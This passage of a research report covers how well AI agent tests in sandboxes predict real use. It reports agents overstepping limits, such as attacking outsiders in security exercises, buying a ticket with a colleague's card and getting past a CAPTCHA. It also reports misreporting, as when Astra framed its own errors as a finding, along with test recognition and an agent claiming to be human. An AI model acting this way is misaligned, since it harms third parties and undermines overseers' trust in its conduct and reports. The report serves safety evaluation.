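UK AISI then built the 100 simulated exercises to see whether the behaviour was more widespread. Mythos 5 tried to deliver harmful code to an outsider in 60% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Claude Opus 4.8 in 8% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%. Opus 5 did so in 1% and Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%, while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 never did.

For the two newer models that both groups tested, these rates are about 30 points lower than Anthropic's. Part of the difference arises because Anthropic's figures include faking an identity, while UK AISI's cover only the last stage of an attack. For Opus 4.8, UK AISI recorded a fake identity in 27% of runs and an attempted delivery in 8%. The scenarios also differed, so neither set of figures is an estimate of how often these models would attack outsiders in real use.

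Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't tell how much of the fall from 60% to about 1% is due to better conduct and how much to better recognition of tests. Anthropic's newer models suspected an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5 did, and models that suspected one generally didn't attack.

GPT-6 Astra's result is uncertain for the opposite reason, since it may have attacked because it thought nobody was there. Its output described the tool results as fabricated in 89% of runs, compared with 24% for GPT-5.6 Sol and less than 10% for the others. The attacks still broke the rules of its exercise, and Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating harmful conduct as important evidence even when a model's output describes the setting as a simulation.

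Models sometimes say they are in a simulation when they aren't. In OpenAI's internal traffic, models thought they were in one in 0.76% of runs. Suppose that an agent says it suspects a simulation in 10% of its tests and 1% of its real tasks, and that one run in ten is a test. Out of 1,000 runs, 10 tests and 9 real tasks would contain the remark, so almost half of the runs containing it would be real.

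### The dilemma of realism

An agent that doubts a replica may behave differently there from how it would on the real site. The usual remedy is a better replica, but an agent that has spent much of its training on good replicas has reason to doubt the real site. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows how the two problems are connected:

odds of a test, given the evidence = prior odds × P(evidence | test) / P(evidence | real)

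Suppose 95% of the booking sites an agent has encountered were replicas, so its prior odds that a new site is a replica are 19 to 1. If the replicas are perfect, everything the agent sees is equally likely on either kind of site, and it remains 95% sure of a test while it books a real table. Now suppose the agent sees five independent features on the real site, each twice as likely there as on a replica. The odds of a test fall to 19 to 32, and the probability to about 37%. But when a replica lacks those features, their absence helps the agent recognize the test.

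Models don't apply this rule reliably, as Mythos 5's handling of the evidence shows. The starting assumption seems to matter, though. Many of Anthropic's training environments are simulations, and the company suggests that its models may therefore lean towards "simulation" when unsure. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model used the artificial setting to excuse reckless or dishonest acts. These episodes were concentrated in tasks on imitation websites and computer screens where a fault blocked the intended solution. In one, the model bought a ticket with a colleague's credit card, reasoning that it was in a sandbox anyway.

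A dead button in a replica can lower an agent's score, and it may also teach the agent that breaking rules is acceptable when a site looks artificial. The evidence for this is incomplete, because the behaviour became less common during Mythos 5's training, which suggests that the training didn't consistently reward it.

### More realistic tests

A perfect replica would leave an agent mistaken about real sites, but it would still be a good test. An agent that can't distinguish the two settings has to behave the same way in both, so any recklessness would appear in the test before it affected a customer. Problems arise when a replica is realistic enough to make an agent doubt whether real sites are real, but the agent can still tell that the replica is fake.

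Tests built from real material come closest to passing for real use. GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed awareness of evaluation in 9.6% of OpenAI's coding tasks that continued real work. In UK AISI's exercises, which were entirely invented, Astra called its tool results fabricated 89% of the time. These measures differ, but the gap is large enough to suggest that real material makes a test more convincing.

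That approach works only for situations that have already occurred. No developer has ordinary records in which an agent is supposed to avoid attacking strangers, and Anthropic had never tested a security exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of reality with signs of simulation. Newer models may also keep noticing flaws that older ones missed. When UK AISI tested three generations of OpenAI's models, each newer generation called its tool results fabricated in a larger share of runs.

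### Conduct that doesn't depend on the answer

Developers could instead train agents to behave acceptably whether or not they believe a setting is real. An agent can act carefully without being certain that its setting is real. Suppose the harm of cancelling a stranger's reservation would be 100 times the benefit of getting the table. The agent should then leave the reservation alone unless the chance that the stranger is real is below 1%. By this reasoning, Mythos 5's estimate of 5% was a reason to stop.

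A rule against any action that would be harmful if real would make security exercises impossible, because they require the agent to attack a practice target. A rule that limits the agent to attacking systems its operator has named avoids this problem. Opus 4.7's response to being plainly refused permission suggests that models can follow such a rule. The tester has to state the scope, which did not happen in any of Anthropic's four exercises, and may have to repeat it throughout a long run.

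Anthropic has some evidence that training helps. It continued training a partly trained version of Mythos 5 with more tasks in which a legitimate obstacle made success impossible and only accepting failure was rewarded. On a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is the most biased reasoning, this version averaged about 2.8, against 4.1 for the released model. Anthropic had prepared early tasks of this kind for Mythos 5 but left them out, partly because staff found the model more usable without them, a decision it now considers a mistake.

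These scores also come from simulated scenarios, which the better-trained version may have learned to recognise. Testers can check for this by looking only at runs in which the model expressed no suspicion, as OpenAI did with Astra. But Mythos 5 identified an alignment test far more often when asked than unprompted, so this check may miss unstated suspicion.

Giving the agent an honest way to stop is simpler. When Anthropic told its internal research model that it could end a broken task without penalty, the model ended the task every time within four turns of losing its target. The early Opus 4.6 also tried to abandon its task after accidentally cutting off its own target, but a fault in the harness stopped the command from working. It tried to give up seven more times during the run.

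### Isolation that holds whatever the agent believes

The surest protection for outsiders is an environment that the agent can't leave. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) requires a test environment to prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. Anthropic believes its own incidents would not have happened if the exercises had been isolated as intended, and its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) counts them as a failure of operational security as well as alignment.

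Isolation protects outsiders but makes a test somewhat less realistic. In *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), UK AISI had a language model simulate every action so that nothing could reach the internet. The test was safe, but in tests of this kind Astra usually said that its tool results were fabricated. Isolation during testing also doesn't protect customers if the agent later behaves the same way on real sites.

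Partial isolation may be a better compromise for many tests. UK AISI's agents needed the internet only to download tools, so they didn't need permission to create accounts or message strangers. The institute is now building finer controls on what its agents can reach, and monitoring that can block actions during a run. ClawBench similarly blocks the final request, so the agent sees a real site but can't complete the order.

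Testers also need to check that the sandbox is sealed off from the internet. Anthropic's exercises were supposed to be sealed, and the instructions described them that way, so the models had a reason to dismiss the real internet as simulated when they reached it. A short program that tried to contact an outside address before each run would have revealed the open connection.

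## How far sandbox results carry over to deployment

A developer who has tested an agent in a sandbox still has to decide what to expect when customers use it. *Transfer* is the degree to which a result from one setting holds in another, and there are four kinds:

- **Level:** the agent succeeds about as often in deployment as it did in the sandbox.
- **Ranking:** the agent that does better in the sandbox also does better in deployment.
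- **Direction of change:** a new version that improves on the old one in the sandbox also improves on it in deployment.
- **Kinds of failure:** the agent fails for the same reasons in both settings.

Each kind can hold without the others. The table gives invented success rates for three agents that book restaurant tables.

| Agent | Replica | Real site |
|---|---|---|
| A | 85% | 62% |
| B | 78% | 55% |
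| C | 60% | 41% |

Agent A beats B and B beats C both in the replica and on the real site, but every agent scores 19 to 23 points lower on the real site. A company could therefore use the replica to choose an agent, but it would mislead customers if it promised them an 85% success rate based on its results.

Suppose an update to A raises its success rate on the replica to 88% but lowers it on the real site to 58%, perhaps because A has learned a shortcut that exists only on the replica. A still leads B in both settings, so the ranking of agents holds, but A's success rate has moved in opposite directions on the replica and the real site. A developer relying on the replica would therefore release an update that makes the product worse.

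An agent might fail 30% of the time both in the sandbox and in deployment, but for different reasons. If it misreads the calendar on the replica but gets stuck at CAPTCHAs on the real site, fixing the calendar problem will help little in deployment.

### Running the same tasks in both settings

The best way to measure transfer is to run the same agents on the same tasks in the sandbox and on the live site, with the same harness and judge. Task difficulty then can't explain a difference in success rates. The two sets of runs should also be done within a few days of each other, before the live site changes.

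Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks once in each setting. It succeeds only on the replica in 25 tasks and only on the real site in 5, and has the same result in both settings in the other 70. The gap is 20 points, with a standard error of

√(25 + 5 − 20²/100)/100 ≈ 0.051

or about 5 points. A hundred tasks are therefore enough to show that the level doesn't transfer.

Testing whether a ranking transfers takes many more runs, because the tester has to compare one agent's lead over another in the two settings. That calculation involves four success rates, each with its own sampling error. With 300 independent runs per agent in each setting and success rates near 60%, the standard error of the change in the lead is

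√(4 × 0.6 × 0.4/300) ≈ 0.057

or 5.7 points. The lead would have to change by about 16 points for the tester to have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level. Using the same tasks for all the runs reduces this figure somewhat.

Very few published studies use the full design. For websites, WebHarbor comes closest. It compared four models on live sites and on replicas of those sites, and the models ranked in the same order in both settings but had different scores. Two studies of simulated customers kept the agent and tasks the same, but each tested only one agent with real people, so neither could show whether agents rank in the same order with simulated and real customers. Most other evidence comes from studies that changed the tasks, the judge or the model along with the setting.

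### Why scores from two benchmarks can't settle it

A common shortcut is to compare an agent's score on a live benchmark with its score on a different, sandboxed one. If S(setting, tasks) is the agent's success rate, L the live benchmark's tasks and R the replica benchmark's tasks, the difference between the two scores is

S(live, L) − S(replica, R) = [S(live, L) − S(replica, L)] + [S(replica, L) − S(replica, R)]

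The first bracket is the effect of the setting, and the second is the difference in difficulty between the two sets of tasks. To separate them, the tester needs S(replica, L), the agent's success rate on the live benchmark's tasks in a replica. That requires building replicas of the live sites, which the shortcut was meant to avoid.

GPT-5.4's published scores show how misleading it can be to predict an agent's performance on live sites from its sandbox results. The model scored 25 points higher on Online-Mind2Web, which uses live sites, than on WebArena-Verified, which uses replicas. But on ClawBench, which also uses live sites, it scored 61 points lower than on WebArena-Verified when run with ClawBench's original harness.

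### Simulated customers and real people

A sandbox for a customer-service agent needs simulated customers as well as a website. In τ-bench, a widely used benchmark, a language model plays a customer who wants, for example, to return an order or change a flight. The agent talks to this customer and uses tools to change the company's records. A program then compares the records with the expected result, and in retail tasks it also checks that the agent gave the customer the required information.

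Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, replaced the simulated customer with 451 people while keeping the same GPT-5.2 agent and 165 tasks. Three separate groups of people covered all the tasks, and 31 language models also played the customer. This design tests whether the agent succeeds as often with human customers as with simulated ones.

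The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose models, reaching 77.8% with some. A developer who relied on one of the models that produced the 77.8% rate would have overestimated the agent's success rate with people by about 14 points.

Zhou and colleagues attribute the agent's higher success rate with simulated customers to those customers being too cooperative. When GPT-4o played the customer, 49.0% of its messages were polite, compared with 15.3% of people's, and only 1.0% were short, compared with 29.0%. The simulated customers also tended to give all their details at once and rarely complained when the agent made a mistake. These differences could plausibly explain the higher success rate, but the study doesn't isolate their effect. In a small experiment on 50 tasks, a prompt that made GPT-5-mini's messages more like people's in some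 respects also made it worse at predicting the agent's success with people.

Some simulators predicted the agent's success rate well. The researchers sorted the tasks into five levels of difficulty, found the difference between the agent's success rates with simulated and human customers at each level, and averaged the sizes of these differences. The average was 9.6 points for GPT-4o. Comparing groups of human customers with one another in the same way gave 8.1 points, which is about what chance would produce in groups of this size. GPT-4o was therefore almost as good a guide to the agent's success with people as another group of people would have been, even though it wrote less like a person than most other simulators did.

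The success rates also depend on τ-bench's checking program, which often disagreed with the people who played the customers. The customers judged the task a success in 70.6% of the runs that the program failed, and in only about 67% of those it passed. These figures imply that the customers judged 68% of all runs successful, close to the program's 63.6%, but they agreed with the program on only 53% of individual runs, no more than would be expected by chance. The customers could also be wrong, since they couldn't see the company's records and might have believed that the agent had made a change when it hadn't. Earlier audits also found faults in some of τ-bench's tasks and checks.

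### Which people the simulation represents

*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar comparison, using a GPT-4o agent on 18 of τ-bench's retail tasks. The participants came from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. The Americans were either White speakers of Standard American English or Black speakers of African American Vernacular English.

The researchers ran each task five times with a simulated customer and chose three tasks at each possible success rate, from 0% to 100%, so the average success rate with simulated customers was 50% by design. The table shows how the agent did with people. The participants from outside the United States were all aged 18 to 34.

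| Customers | Agent's success rate |
|---|---|
| Simulated | 50.0% |
| American, Standard American English | 50.6% |
| American, African American Vernacular English | 39.4% |
| Indian | 46.2% |
| Kenyan | 43.5% |
| Nigerian | 43.7% |

The average level in the sandbox carried over almost perfectly for speakers of Standard American English but was about 11 points too high for speakers of African American Vernacular English. The difference between these groups remained after the researchers accounted for age, education and experience with AI, and it was about 19 points among people aged 55 and over. The differences between countries were not statistically significant. A company whose customers differ from the people in a validation study therefore can't assume the study's level will apply to its customers.

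Close averages can also hide large errors on individual tasks. With Americans, the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks it had always failed with simulated customers, and 39.0% of the time on tasks where its success rate with simulated customers had been 60%. Seshadri and colleagues conclude that simulation underestimates agents on the hardest tasks and overestimates them on moderately difficult ones.

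Task selection probably explains part of the first result. A task that the agent completes 15% of the time has a 44% chance of producing five failures in a row, so the agent's true success rate on some of the "0%" tasks was probably above zero. New runs of those tasks with simulated customers would have produced some successes too. Selection can't easily explain the second result. The agent averaged 67.8% over all 115 retail tasks, so new runs of tasks selected at 60% would be more likely to score higher than lower. However, the second result comes from only three tasks.

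The model used to simulate the customer also affects an agent's score. On all 115 retail tasks, the same agent scored 67.0% when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. Two developers using different simulators could therefore report scores about nine points apart for identical agents.

The kinds of failure carried over less well than average performance did. The researchers examined 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with people, and held the agent alone responsible for 48.9% and 24.5% of them, respectively. The true difference could be anywhere from about 5 to 44 percentage points, but the result suggests that a developer who studied only simulated conversations would focus too much on the agent's own errors and too little on misunderstandings with customers.

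However, participants in both studies were paid to play a customer with a goal they had read in the instructions. A real customer returning shoes knows which pair they bought and cares more about the refund. Some of the mistakes the researchers attributed to human customers may therefore be less common in deployment.

### Code that passes tests and code that maintainers accept

In software engineering, researchers can test whether sandbox results carry over to deployment by evaluating the same code change, called a patch, in two ways. SWE-bench Verified has 500 real problems from open-source projects and uses automated tests to check whether an agent's patch solves each one. In practice, a patch also has to satisfy the project's maintainers, who decide whether to merge it into the official version.

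For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers from three SWE-bench projects reviewed 296 patches by five models, covering 95 problems. The maintainers didn't know whether a patch came from a person or a model. They mainly reviewed patches that had passed the tests, and METR counted patches that failed as rejected.

The published counts imply that about 56% of the models' patches passed the tests and that the maintainers would have merged about 21%. But maintainers can disagree about whether code is good enough to merge. When METR had them review 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged, they accepted only 68%. METR therefore divided the models' merge rates by 0.68, which reduced the gap between tests and maintainers from 35 points to 24.

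The 68% is uncertain by about 13 points either way because it is based on only 47 human patches. The gap would be about 18 points if the true figure were 55%, and about 30 points if it were 81%. In either case, the level of the sandbox results clearly doesn't carry over to deployment.

The maintainers may have been too strict or the tests too lenient, but the tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that tests in open-source projects often check for one particular solution and can reject a different one that works. METR checked 27 problems for this error and found it in one. With so small a sample, the true rate could be as high as about 19%, so the real gap could be somewhat smaller than 24 points.

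Gains in test scores carried over only partly to merge rates. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4 Opus, the number of patches that passed the tests rose from 51 to 60, but the merge rate hardly changed. Most of the progress was on patches that had failed the tests and now passed but were badly written. Claude 4.5 Sonnet then improved mainly in code quality, which the tests don't measure. Across all five models, the merge rate rose by 9.6 points a year less than the test score. METR considers this only weak evidence of slower progress, because the difference falls to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when the analysis includes only models that were the best at their release.

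The maintainers rejected patches for faults the tests missed. Some patches didn't solve the problem or broke other code, while others worked but were too long or ignored the project's conventions. GPT-5 passed 61 problems, about as many as Claude 4 Opus, but METR found GPT-5's code quality substantially weaker than that of Anthropic's models.

These results don't show that the models couldn't write acceptable patches. A human developer usually revises a patch after a maintainer comments on it, while the models had one attempt and no feedback. The benchmark's problems are also small. The human solutions changed about 17 lines on average, compared with more than 500 in an earlier METR study, so the gap may differ for larger changes. The newest model in the study was Claude 4.5 Sonnet, and current models may do better.

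### Hacking exercises and a university network

Security researchers usually test agents on capture-the-flag exercises. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) instead tested them on a university's computer science network of about 8,000 machines, where ten human professionals also searched for weaknesses. The researchers scored each finding by its technical difficulty and by the damage an attacker could do with it.

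The researchers tested ARTEMIS, a harness they had built that runs several agents at once and can continue for many hours. They also tested an existing harness, CyAgent. The table compares the results on the network with those on Cybench, a set of exercises.

| Harness and model | Cybench | Score on the network | Valid findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARTEMIS with GPT-5 | 48.6% | 53.2 | 6 |
| CyAgent with GPT-5 | 45.9% | 19.4 | 4 |
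| CyAgent with Claude Sonnet 4 | 35% | 23.6 | 4 |

The exercises and the network are scored differently, so comparing them can't show whether the level of performance carries over, but it offers some evidence on whether a change to the agent helps in both. On Cybench, replacing CyAgent with ARTEMIS made almost no difference to GPT-5's score. The two percentages match 18 and 17 successes out of 37 tasks. On the network, the same change nearly tripled the score. A developer who tested ARTEMIS only on exercises might have concluded that it wasn't worth using.

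The size of this effect depends on the scoring, since ARTEMIS found only two more valid weaknesses than CyAgent with the same model. The researchers also counted ARTEMIS's first ten hours of work, while CyAgent stopped on its own in under two. But ARTEMIS was designed partly to keep working for longer, and short exercises give that ability little chance to help.

GPT-5 beat Sonnet 4 by 11 points on the exercises but scored 4.2 points below it on the network when both used the same harness. The 4.2-point gap is smaller than the five points the scoring system gives for the severity of a single serious weakness, and each combination of model and harness ran only once. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that they had too few runs for statistical tests, so this reversal is not good evidence that the ranking fails to transfer.

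Testing on the network revealed failures that exercises tend to hide. An exercise directs the agent to one machine known to have a weakness, while on the network the agent must first find a promising machine among thousands. ARTEMIS missed four weaknesses that people had found, but it found each at least once when the researchers gave it hints. This suggests it could often exploit a weakness once it knew where to look.

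False reports were another problem. Five of the 11 weaknesses that ARTEMIS reported with GPT-5 were invalid. In one case, it took a web server's "OK" message as proof that it had logged in, when the server had only returned it to the login page. In a capture-the-flag exercise, this mistake wouldn't count as a success, because the agent has to produce the hidden data.

A second version of ARTEMIS, which used several models, beat nine of the ten professionals. It may not do as well in a real attack, because the university's IT staff knew about the test and approved suspicious actions that they would normally have blocked.

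### A simulated vending machine and a real shop

Vending-Bench (Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson, Andon Labs, 2025) tests whether an agent can run a business over a long period. The agent starts with $500 and a simulated vending machine. It orders stock by email, sets prices and pays a daily fee, while a formula determines how much customers buy. Over five runs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average of about $2,200 in cash and stock. A person finished with $844 in a single run.

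In Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in spring 2025. The shop's value fell from about $1,000 to less than $800. Claude sold some items below cost, gave discounts to staff who asked for them and told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist.

A profit in the simulation and a loss in the shop suggest that the simulated level of performance did not carry over, but the comparison is weak because the two tests used different models and Project Vend was a single run. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's worst simulated run also ended slightly below its starting $500, so one unprofitable month in the shop is compatible with the range of simulated results.

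The customers are a more convincing explanation for the difference. Simulated customers could only buy or not buy, but Anthropic's staff could message the agent and bargain with it. Many of them also enjoyed testing its limits, so they were probably harder to deal with than ordinary shoppers. The loss may overstate how badly the agent would have done elsewhere.

Some failures appeared in both settings. In the simulation, agents sometimes misunderstood a delivery or a fee and then behaved increasingly strangely, and one tried to report the daily fee to the FBI. In the shop, Claude claimed during parts of two days to be a person who could deliver products while wearing a blazer. The simulation therefore gave some warning that agents could lose track of their situation in a long run, but no warning that they would give in to customers who asked for discounts.

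Anthropic later reported that newer models ran the shop mostly at a profit. Newer models did better in simulation too. But Anthropic had also given the agent better tools and procedures, which may account for much of the improvement in the shop.

### Benchmark scores and work at Epoch AI

The research group Epoch AI combines each model's results on many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It also gives models tasks from its own staff's work, such as designing graphics and planning research, and grades the results by hand against the standard it expects of employees. Comparing the two shows whether models that rank higher on benchmarks also do better work in a particular workplace.

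In October 2026 the two rankings agreed fairly well. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both met 65% of the grading criteria on average, more than any other model. The two were also close on the index, where Lee put Astra at 166 and Fable at 164 in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*.

The agreement was gone by November, when *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested the next versions of both models. They roughly tied on the index again, but Fable 5.2 met 82% of the criteria and GPT-6.2 Astra met 65%.

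One possible reason is that the index averages over different abilities. Lee found that the earlier version of Astra was ahead of Fable in mathematics but behind it in software engineering, where they scored 164 and 167. Two models with the same average can therefore perform differently on tasks that depend more on one ability than another. If this is the reason, the 17-point difference comes from the different mixes of tasks in the index and Epoch's work, and a benchmark with the right mix might have predicted it.

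Chance is another possible explanation. The October test had 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). If the November test had about as many, and the difference between the two models varied from task to task with a standard deviation of 25 points, the 95% confidence interval for the average difference would run from about 0 to 34 points. The standard deviation is an assumption, but the calculation shows that a large difference on so few tasks can still be imprecise.

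The level at which a model becomes useful is also hard to infer from these percentages. None of the six models in the November test met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. If a task has ten criteria and a model meets each one independently 82% of the time, it will meet all ten in only 14% of attempts (0.82¹⁰). At 65% per criterion, it will do so in about 1%. A model can therefore do well on most parts of a task but rarely produce work that an employer would accept without changes.

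The graders also found failures that automatic scoring could easily miss. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to write their answers, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. Hong and colleagues found that models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that required judgment. Benchmarks favour clearly defined tasks because those are easier to grade, so benchmark scores are likely to overestimate how well a model will do on the rest of a job.

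One of Epoch's tasks did transfer to everyday use. Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable basic chart on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its own work. Epoch also removed the task from the test, which is sensible because the test is meant to track what models still can't do. But because the average score excludes this success, it understates how much of the original work models can handle.

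### Correcting a sandbox score with a small live test

The gap varies so much in size and direction between cases that a developer can't use another study's estimate to correct for it. Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators for broad comparisons between agents, then having people complete a smaller set of tasks that covers every domain and includes both easy and hard cases. The developer can then check whether the ranking of agents and the main conclusions stay the same.

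A small live test can correct a success rate measured on a replica. Suppose an agent completes 80% of 2,000 booking tasks on the replica. The developer picks 200 of those tasks at random, runs them on the real site as well, and finds that the agent's success rate on them is 15 percentage points lower there than on the replica. The corrected estimate for the real site is 80 − 15 = 65%.

The replica makes this estimate more precise only if the two settings agree often enough on individual tasks. The 200 live runs alone would give a standard error of about 3.4 points. If the agent succeeds only on the replica in 32 tasks and only on the real site in 2, using the replica results reduces the standard error to about 2.8 points, as much as running some 90 more live tasks would. If those counts are 50 and 20, the replica's success rate is still 15 points higher, but the standard error rises to about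 4.0, so the developer would get a better estimate of the success rate from the live runs alone.

The correction applies only to the agent and tasks in the comparison. An update may help on the replica but not on the real site, so the developer has to repeat the live runs after a major change to the agent or the site. The developer should also compare the failures in the two settings, because a correct estimate of 65% doesn't show what to fix.

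## What law and research ethics allow

To correct a replica's score with 200 runs on the real site, a tester has to send an agent to someone else's server 200 times. Even if the agent is the tester's own, whether the tester may do this, and may read and change the agent's traffic, depends on whether the tester is a party to the communication, whether the test affects the site, whether it exposes anyone else's data, and whether the site permits automated access. Different laws apply to each of these questions, so a tester can comply with wiretap law and still break a contract.

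### Who is a party to the communication

The US Wiretap Act prohibits intentionally using a device to acquire the contents of an electronic communication, as a proxy does when it decrypts a page. The Act exempts anyone who is a party to the communication or has the prior consent of one party, unless they intend to commit a crime or a civil wrong such as fraud. Software isn't a legal person, so the party is presumably whoever runs the agent. A tester who sends their own agent to a booking site and records the exchange therefore has a strong defence under federal law.

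The defence is weaker for a developer that monitors its agent in a customer's browser, because the parties to the communication are then the customer and the restaurant. In 2020 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, held that Facebook did not become a party to its users' visits to other websites by secretly receiving copies of the requests their browsers sent to those sites. A developer that monitors its agent this way needs the customer's consent.

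State laws can require more. California prohibits reading a message in transit without the consent of all parties. Courts there have held that taking part in a conversation doesn't count as eavesdropping on it, so a tester who runs the proxy is probably not liable, but an outside company that runs it for the tester may be. In *Graham v. Noom* (2021), a federal judge in California treated a software supplier as an extension of the website that hired it. In *Javier v. Assurance IQ* (2023), another judge treated a supplier as a third party because it was capable of using the data for its own purposes.

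California requires everyone's consent to record a confidential conversation, even when one of the participants makes the recording. If an agent phones a restaurant to book a table, the tester may need permission from the person who answers before recording the call.

In the European Union, the ePrivacy Directive of 2002 prohibits anyone other than the users of a communication from intercepting it without those users' consent. It defines a user as a natural person, so it is unclear how the rule applies to a company running an agent. National laws can add further restrictions. German criminal law, for example, prohibits people from secretly recording private speech, even in conversations they are part of.

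### What the site receives

A proxy like that of Chen and colleagues leaves the site's content alone, but it still forwards every request to the site's server.

The extra load from testing an agent on a live site is rarely a legal problem. In *eBay v. Bidder's Edge* (2000), a court ordered a company to stop sending eBay about 100,000 automated requests a day, up to about 1.5% of the site's total, partly because other companies might do the same. The Supreme Court of California held in *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003) that this kind of claim requires actual or threatened harm to the computer system. A benchmark that loads a few thousand pages across many sites falls far below either standard.

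Test runs can affect a site even when they add little load. If a booking site holds a table for five minutes while a guest fills in the form, twenty-four test runs at one restaurant would keep a table from other guests for up to two hours, even if the tester blocked every final request. Zhang and colleagues let analytics traffic through, so the sites' statistics include the agents' visits. A shop would see unusually many customers leaving at the checkout. An agent that clicks on an advertisement may also cost the advertiser money.

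### Other people's data

A restaurant's page contains the names and photographs of people who reviewed it, and a private seller's page may contain a home address. A tester who records video, screenshots and network traffic keeps this personal data even if the agent's task, such as finding a free table, didn't require it.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) treats recording and storing personal information as processing, even if people have published it themselves. It applies to testers established in the EU, and to testers elsewhere if they offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor people's behaviour there, which a test of a booking agent usually wouldn't do.

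A tester covered by the GDPR needs a legal basis for processing personal data. The most likely one is "legitimate interests", for which the tester must have a lawful purpose, need the data for that purpose, and judge that the interests of the people concerned don't outweigh it. The tester must also collect no more than necessary, so a tester who needs only table availability should blur or delete the reviews. People normally have a right to be told if the tester has obtained their data indirectly. Researchers may be exempt if telling people would take disproportionate effort, but they must still protect those people's interests, for example by publishing a notice.

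Sending a screenshot to another company's model discloses its contents to that company, and publishing the recordings makes their contents public. Health information has stricter rules. A customer who agrees to let a developer replay their booking request can't consent on behalf of friends whose allergies it mentions.

A replica avoids these problems only if its builders invent the people in it. WebArena's sites contain data taken from the real sites they imitate, so running a test on the tester's own server doesn't by itself make the data private or anonymous.

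### Hacking laws and automated visitors

The main US anti-hacking law is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), which allows prosecutions and private lawsuits. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), a company bringing a lawsuit like Amazon's must prove that the defendant intentionally accessed a protected computer without authorisation or beyond what was authorised, obtained information, and caused at least $5,000 in losses within a year.

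In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a police officer had used a police database to look up a number plate in exchange for money. The Supreme Court held that he had not violated the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, because he was entitled to use the database, although not for that purpose. The Court compared access to a gate that is either up or down, regardless of the user's purpose. By this reasoning, a tester who may open a page as an ordinary customer doesn't violate the Act by opening it for research. But the Court left open whether a contract can restrict access or only a technical barrier can.

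In *hiQ v. LinkedIn* (2022), the Ninth Circuit held that collecting data from public profiles probably wasn't access "without authorization". The ruling helps testers whose agents read public pages, but many bookings and purchases require an account.

In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), academics wanted to create fictitious profiles on job websites to test for discrimination. A federal court concluded that breaking the sites' terms of service would not violate the CFAA. In 2022 the Department of Justice told federal prosecutors not to bring charges for good-faith security research, or merely for creating fictional accounts on hiring, housing or rental sites. The policy doesn't prevent private lawsuits.

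EU law similarly distinguishes between breaking terms of service and bypassing technical barriers. The 2013 directive on attacks against information systems requires countries to criminalise unauthorised access that infringes a security measure. Under its preamble, breaking terms of service should not be a crime in itself.

An agent that gets past a CAPTCHA creates more legal risk than one that ignores a website's terms of use. In *Ticketmaster v. RMG* (2007), a US court found that software for getting past Ticketmaster's CAPTCHA probably violated the ban on circumventing technical protection of copyrighted works. GLM-5 may have created this risk for the people running the test when it tried to get past Zillow's check for human visitors. They could have avoided the risk by stopping the run at the check.

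### What the terms of service add

Although hiQ won on hacking law, the district court later found that it had broken LinkedIn's user agreement by collecting data and using fake profiles, according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026). The case ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent injunction against hiQ. The court's finding is relevant to any live test that registers accounts in invented names.

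Whether the terms bind a tester depends largely on how the tester encountered them. Someone who creates an account usually has to click to accept them, but in *Nguyen v. Barnes & Noble* (2014), the Ninth Circuit held that a link at the bottom of a page did not bind a customer who had no other notice of the terms. In *Meta v. Bright Data* (2024), a district court found that the terms of Facebook and Instagram didn't prohibit collecting public data while logged out. A test that only reads pages without an account is therefore much safer than one that logs in.

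European law also lets sites restrict access by contract. In *Ryanair v. PR Aviation* (2015), the EU's Court of Justice held that an airline could use its terms to limit the reuse of flight data even if no copyright or database right protected the data.

A site that objects to a small test is more likely to close the account than to sue, since its losses are small and a lawsuit is expensive. But a permanent injunction, like the one against hiQ, would end a benchmark that depends on that site.

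### Amazon v. Perplexity

Courts had little law to apply to AI agents until Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity. Perplexity's browser, Comet, has an optional assistant that can shop for its user. In *Demand to Cease and Desist*, Kaba (2025) wrote on Amazon's behalf that Perplexity had persistently refused to be transparent about its agents and must stop sending them covertly into Amazon's store. The letter is dated 31 October 2025, and Amazon sued four days later.

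On 9 March 2026 a district court barred the agents in Perplexity's Comet browser from the password-protected parts of Amazon's site, as PPC Land's *Court blocks Perplexity's Comet browser from Amazon's accounts* (2026) reports. The Ninth Circuit paused the order about a week later. In their *Brief of Amici Curiae American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), the American Civil Liberties Union and the Knight First Amendment Institute asked the Ninth Circuit to reverse the order on appeal.

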